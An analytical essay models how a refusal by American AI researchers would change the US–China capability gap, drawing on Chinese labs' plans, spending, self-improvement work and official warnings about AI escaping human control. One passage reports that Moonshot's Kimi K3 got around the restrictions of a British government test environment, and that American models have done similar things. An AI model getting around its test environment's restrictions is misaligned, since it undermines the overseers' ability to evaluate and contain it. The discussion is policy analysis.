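Chinese labs don't slow down at first. The day after a refusal, they are still seven months behind and have that much American progress to learn from, so their speed is still one. If *r* is 0.5 and American labs have stopped, Chinese labs' speed falls to about 0.8 after three months. Someone looking at Chinese releases in the first few months would probably conclude that the refusal had made no difference.

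The simple calculation earlier assumed a constant Chinese speed, *p*. If American labs worked at half speed for a year and *p* stayed at 1, a seven-month lead would fall to one month. In this model, *p* averages about 0.79, 0.84 or 0.92 over that year, depending on *r*, so two to three and a half months of the lead would remain.

If Chinese labs took up the refused work, *r* would rise, because they would be doing extra work of their own. If *r* jumped from 0.5 to 0.6 and *k* stayed the same, Chinese speed would rise to 1.1 at once, and China would catch up 8.5 months after a complete American stop instead of 9.7. If the labs merely continued as before, their speed would not rise above one. An early acceleration beyond what they had already planned would therefore be the best sign that they were taking up refused work.

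Migration alone would have little effect. In the earlier example with 350 refusers, China's top tier grew by 3.5% if every Chinese-origin refuser moved to China. If that raised *r* by 3.5%, from 0.5 to about 0.52, Chinese labs would catch up roughly a week sooner. New chips or a few exceptional leaders could matter more.

### How fast could Chinese labs go alone?

A steady gap doesn't determine *r*, because every row of the table fits a gap of seven months equally well. Chinese labs also now advance at about the same speed as American ones. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 puts Moonshot's progress at 13.8 points a year and Z.AI's at 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and more for Anthropic. But that speed doesn't determine *r* either, because it combines the progress Chinese labs make by learning from American labs with the progress they would make anyway.

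We can learn a little more from sudden changes in the gap. In May 2024 it was 14 months. R1 came out eight months later, about four months after the preview of o1. If the gap really fell from 14 months to four, Chinese labs made 18 months of progress in eight, or more than two units a month. The model can't produce a speed above two from a gap of 14 months, even if *r* is zero. Either Chinese labs were improving rapidly on their own that year, or they can copy a single new idea much faster than the model allows. The second explanation fits the o1 case well, but we can't tell from the gap alone which is right.

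The Chinese inventions described above and the number of Chinese labs both make a very low *r* unlikely. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. CAISI had noticed the same growing depth when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Having many teams makes China less likely to stall if one picks the wrong approach, but teams building similar models also repeat a lot of each other's work.

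An *r* close to one also seems unlikely. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index in the period it studied, so Chinese labs have almost no record of advancing when nobody is ahead of them. As of July, scaling01 had seen scientific breakthroughs from American models but none from Chinese ones. Chinese labs also have far fewer chips, and advancing without a leader to follow takes more experiments. *r* can also fall. Moonshot expects the time between its releases to at least double if it loses its overseas compute.

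AI systems now do part of the research that goes into building new ones, and this could raise *r* over time. One such task is writing kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a calculation. Faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. According to scaling01, K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels in July, though it was far behind in mathematics. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro improved most at tasks that require repeated coding, debugging and revision, which make up much of a research engineer's work.

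A Chinese lab that already has such an assistant would keep it after an American refusal and could use it to build a better one. In the model, *r* would then rise every few months instead of staying fixed, and a long stoppage would shrink the lead by more than a short one would suggest. The shortage of chips limits this too, because running thousands of AI researchers at once takes a lot of computing power.

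On this evidence, a value near the middle of the table seems most plausible, and it is probably rising. This is a judgment, and values as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.8 are also defensible.

### Where the model misleads

The model treats AI capability as one number, but K3 was ahead at writing web pages and far behind at breaking into networks. Chinese labs would therefore learn nothing from a slowdown in American web design about how they would fare in cybersecurity. If researchers refuse one kind of work, the gap between American and Chinese labs and the Chinese labs' own pace should be measured in that field.

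It also treats American labs as one leader, although the frontier might hardly slow if researchers at only one of them refused. Even if every American lab stopped its research, they could keep releasing models they had already trained. Chinese labs would then have new examples for several more months, so their slowdown would start later.

American companies can also change *k* by publishing less, hiding more of their models' reasoning or releasing their best models only to a few customers. If a refusal came with more secrecy, Chinese labs would slow sooner than the table suggests. If researchers refused because they wanted the public to know more about AI, and published what they knew, Chinese labs would slow later.

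The model also assumes that only lost time separates the two sides. Part of the gap comes from chips, and Chinese labs can't close that part by reading papers. They might need more than 8 to 12 months to match the last American models if those models required more computing power than any Chinese lab could assemble. But an American stoppage would also give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up, and it could free Nvidia chips for other buyers. Investors might also back Chinese labs as the new leaders. Beijing's decisions could move *r* in either direction.

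If Chinese labs pulled ahead and American researchers then went back to work, the Americans might regain the lead within months. As followers, they could study Chinese open-weight models, and they would still have more chips. This assumes that the Chinese labs kept publishing and had not used their lead to do something irreversible.

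## Would Chinese labs and the Chinese government want the refused work?

Chinese labs have enough researchers to take up more work, and the government could probably find the chips for one more large project. But someone in China would also have to want the work. Spending and products are better evidence of that than public statements, which are weak evidence because founders may talk about AGI to attract investors and officials may talk about safety to impress other governments.

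### What lab leaders say they want

Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). The remark comes from the same unconfirmed transcript as his complaints about compute. In a longer account on ifeng, his plan has reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026. Next he expects models that keep learning as they work, then AI that improves itself and helps people build better AI, and finally robots. DeepSeek has given up video generation and 3D to focus on this plan. Liang also wants to cut the American lead to six or even three months with a fraction of the computing power, but he did not describe how DeepSeek would take the lead itself.

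Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September, when he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, the path to superintelligence (李, 2026, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*). Alibaba is training Qwen 4 and plans later models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as its largest model now. Alibaba (2026) also described a month of fully automated runs in which Qwen3.8-Max designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors. After 33 rounds, and with other training methods also contributing, the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index had risen from 40 to 45.

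Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and set aside 60% of it, or nearly $3 billion, for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Its co-founder Tang Jie said one of its models had taken two weeks to triple the throughput of the system that serves it. Tang thought that Z.AI was still far from real recursive self-improvement, but that the smallest version of the loop now existed.

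jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That may be true of DeepSeek, but it doesn't fit Wu, who says he is aiming for superintelligence.

### What they sell

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge little for access. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 to a quarter of the original, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company wants only a reasonable profit. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes low margins and open models as part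 of the same philosophy of restraint.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that open releases also earn researchers credibility abroad, and that the success of open models pushed even Baidu, which had argued for closed ones, to release models openly. They are unsure whether Chinese AI companies can make money from open models in the long run.

The government mainly wants companies and public services to use AI. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for adoption in science, industry, public services and government. Luong argues that cheap open models help factories and robot makers adopt AI, and that the data they collect can then improve the models. This strategy doesn't require China to have the world's best model.

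A lab with this business model has little commercial reason to pursue a narrow, dangerous project. Almost no factory needs a model that can design pathogens, and a lab that gives away its weights can't charge much for the ability. The state could pay for such a project, though. If a Chinese lab did build the capability and released the weights as usual, anyone could download it, which would be worse than one American company keeping it behind safeguards.

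### How much money they have

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures understate China's resources because they leave out state investment funds and subsidies. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. Beijing also subsidizes the use of existing models.

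Private investment figures also miss most of what large companies spend from their own profits. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, while China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put Chinese spending at $98 billion. The ratio of US to Chinese spending is therefore about 9 to 1 using Bloomberg's figure for China and under 4 to 1 using Bank of America's, though the two figures may not count the same spenders.

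State support probably doesn't close the gap in private investment, because it would have to be worth more than $270 billion a year, nearly three times Bank of America's figure for Chinese capital spending. More funding also wouldn't let Chinese labs buy chips that the United States won't sell. But investors' interest is growing quickly. Z.AI's September fundraising alone was worth more than a third of the AI Index's total for China.

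Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026, which doesn't suggest a crash program to build superintelligence. Alibaba, however, expects to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). By comparison, SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in mid-2026 and hopes to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027.

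### The work that researchers object to

Some researchers don't want to help build superintelligence. Alibaba and Z.AI are already working on AI that improves itself, which Wu considers the way to build superintelligence. No Chinese law forbids this work, and the two companies would probably do more of it if they had more chips.

China is already developing military AI, and its 2017 national AI plan included military uses. In 2018, Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon someone could switch off after launch. In September 2026, one of China's UN representatives urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race, but neither statement prevents China's army from building autonomous weapons.

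The leading Chinese labs may have little to do with the refused work. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes them all as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That is one author's judgment, and a lab's military ties matter less when it publishes its weights, because the army can download the model without asking the lab.

Mass surveillance has been routine in China for years. In 2019, the US government put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist for their part in surveilling Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. China's privacy law limits what companies can do with personal data but leaves the police wide discretion. If American researchers refused to help their government watch Americans, Chinese police would have no new reason to watch more people.

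China has stricter rules than the United States on some testing before release. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess them for security and register them with the authorities, who care especially about political content. The rules are less strict about catastrophic risks. Chinese standards let developers hire outside safety assessors, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, but that is not a requirement to do so. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. American models have done similar things, so this doesn't show that Moonshot tests less than its rivals. In any case, when a researcher in San Francisco refuses to approve a hasty release, that doesn't make Chinese labs release their own models more hastily.

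For all four kinds of work, then, Chinese organizations already do what Western researchers might refuse, so a refusal by itself would not shift any of that work to China. Hacking is a harder case because Chinese models are well behind the best American ones at it, and the state has obvious uses for the skill. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That gives Beijing a reason to want similar models, though it would have faced one less threat if Western researchers had refused to build Mythos.

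### What Beijing says about losing control

Since September 2024, the Chinese government has warned that AI could escape human control. A safety framework issued that month under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

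In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

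In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown.

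Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chinese leaders are more immediately afraid of people using AI to destabilize society than of AI acting on its own. A government with that fear might restrict what chatbots can say and who can use them, while still encouraging labs to make them as capable as possible.

### Do these words bind anyone?

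The safety frameworks are guidance, and China had no general AI law in early December 2026. The promise to speed one up gives little indication of what it will contain. "Human control" is vague enough to cover most of what the labs are doing. Tang says that people at Z.AI still set the goals, build the systems that give the AI feedback and review every risky change. Alibaba, by contrast, boasted in September, two months after Xi's speech, of a month of work without people. Z.AI raised its money for self-improvement the same month.

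The Chinese government decides which chatbots the public can use, stops some AI researchers from traveling and told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. But it hasn't publicly used such powers to make a lab train a less capable model. That inaction is a better guide to current policy than the warnings, though the warnings could lead to stricter rules.

Talks with the United States have produced even less that anyone could enforce. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September, Xiao, who helps run a security research center at Tsinghua University, wrote that Beijing still hadn't said publicly what it wanted from the talks.

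Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but didn't explain them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that point, and China's record of the meeting is short. Without a text, neither side can accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and no lab knows what it would have to change. The talks may still be useful if officials turn them into something specific.

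### Can Chinese researchers refuse?

Some leading Chinese researchers are openly worried about self-improving AI. According to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Tang considers self-improvement essential for reaching AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. Tang takes these risks seriously but continues the work. Xiao reports that people at China's leading labs have become more willing to discuss how to govern the technology. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval.

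Scientists may find it risky to say more. Xiao calls for meetings in third countries or online, where scientists can disagree without consequences for themselves or their employers and without worrying that attending will make travel harder. A Chinese researcher who joined an international call to stop some kind of work could face questions from their own government and still have trouble getting an American visa.

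Refusing together would be harder still. China has no independent trade unions, and the law doesn't protect a right to strike. Chinese programmers organized online in 2019 against working from nine to nine, six days a week, and got a lot of attention. But they were complaining to employers about hours, and refusing to work on weapons or surveillance would challenge the state. There is no well-known case of a Chinese lab's staff stopping a project on ethical grounds, as Google's staff did with Maven. Quiet objections would rarely become public, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that everyone agrees.

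Individual researchers have some power because their employers are afraid of losing them. Liang told investors that the one thing he couldn't compromise on was keeping his team stable. A DeepSeek researcher who disliked a project could probably ask for another one or move to a competitor, but a colleague might still do the work.

### Would China overtake or ease off?

Many people expect China to treat an American slowdown as a chance to get ahead. The best evidence is Beijing's reaction when Amodei proposed a slowdown in an essay in September 2026. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and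 vicious competition". Ten days after the essay, Alibaba announced plans for much larger models.

But the essay also asked for chip controls on China, so Beijing was not responding to an offer of equal restraint. American labs hadn't slowed down either. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) emphasized this, citing Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that month. Alibaba must have planned its announcement long before the essay appeared.

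Still, a fairer offer might not end the suspicion. Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to were both trying to contain China. Someone who believes that will probably see a slowdown as a trick.

The opposite view is that China is racing partly because America is, and would ease off if American pressure eased. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese networks remain exposed. That fear gives China a reason to support limits on misuse, but the same contributor expects Beijing to keep promoting AI agents because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. The Cairo Review essay argues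 that American chip controls block cooperation on safety, and Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions just before talks. If they are right, Chinese restraint would depend on what else Washington did. Neither can point to a case in which China slowed AI development because America had.

The two reactions would affect the American lead very differently. In the earlier example, a year of American work at half speed cut a seven-month lead to one month if Chinese labs kept their old speed. The lead would disappear if they worked 10% faster (7 + (0.5 − 1.1) × 12 = −0.2 months) and shrink to 3.4 months if they worked 20% slower. The 10% and 20% figures are invented and cover only deliberate changes of pace.

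Chinese labs are unlikely to slow down deliberately unless the government orders it, because they compete with each other. Reuters reported that DeepSeek gave up its policy of refusing outside money as ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.AI put it under pressure. Those rivals would still be there if OpenAI stopped work. But the labs already want to go as fast as their chips allow, so they could not speed up much just because they saw an opening. They would most likely carry on with their existing plans, at least for the first year or so.

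A refusal by employees would also give the Chinese government little to negotiate over. Two governments can each promise to slow down if the other does, and look for ways to verify it. Researchers who refuse because they think the work is wrong aren't offering China a deal, and they can't lift chip controls or promise that their employers won't replace them. They could make their refusal conditional on Chinese labs doing the same, but researchers in China would have trouble responding publicly. A refusal might still help indirectly if it pushed the US government to offer China a limit on both countries.
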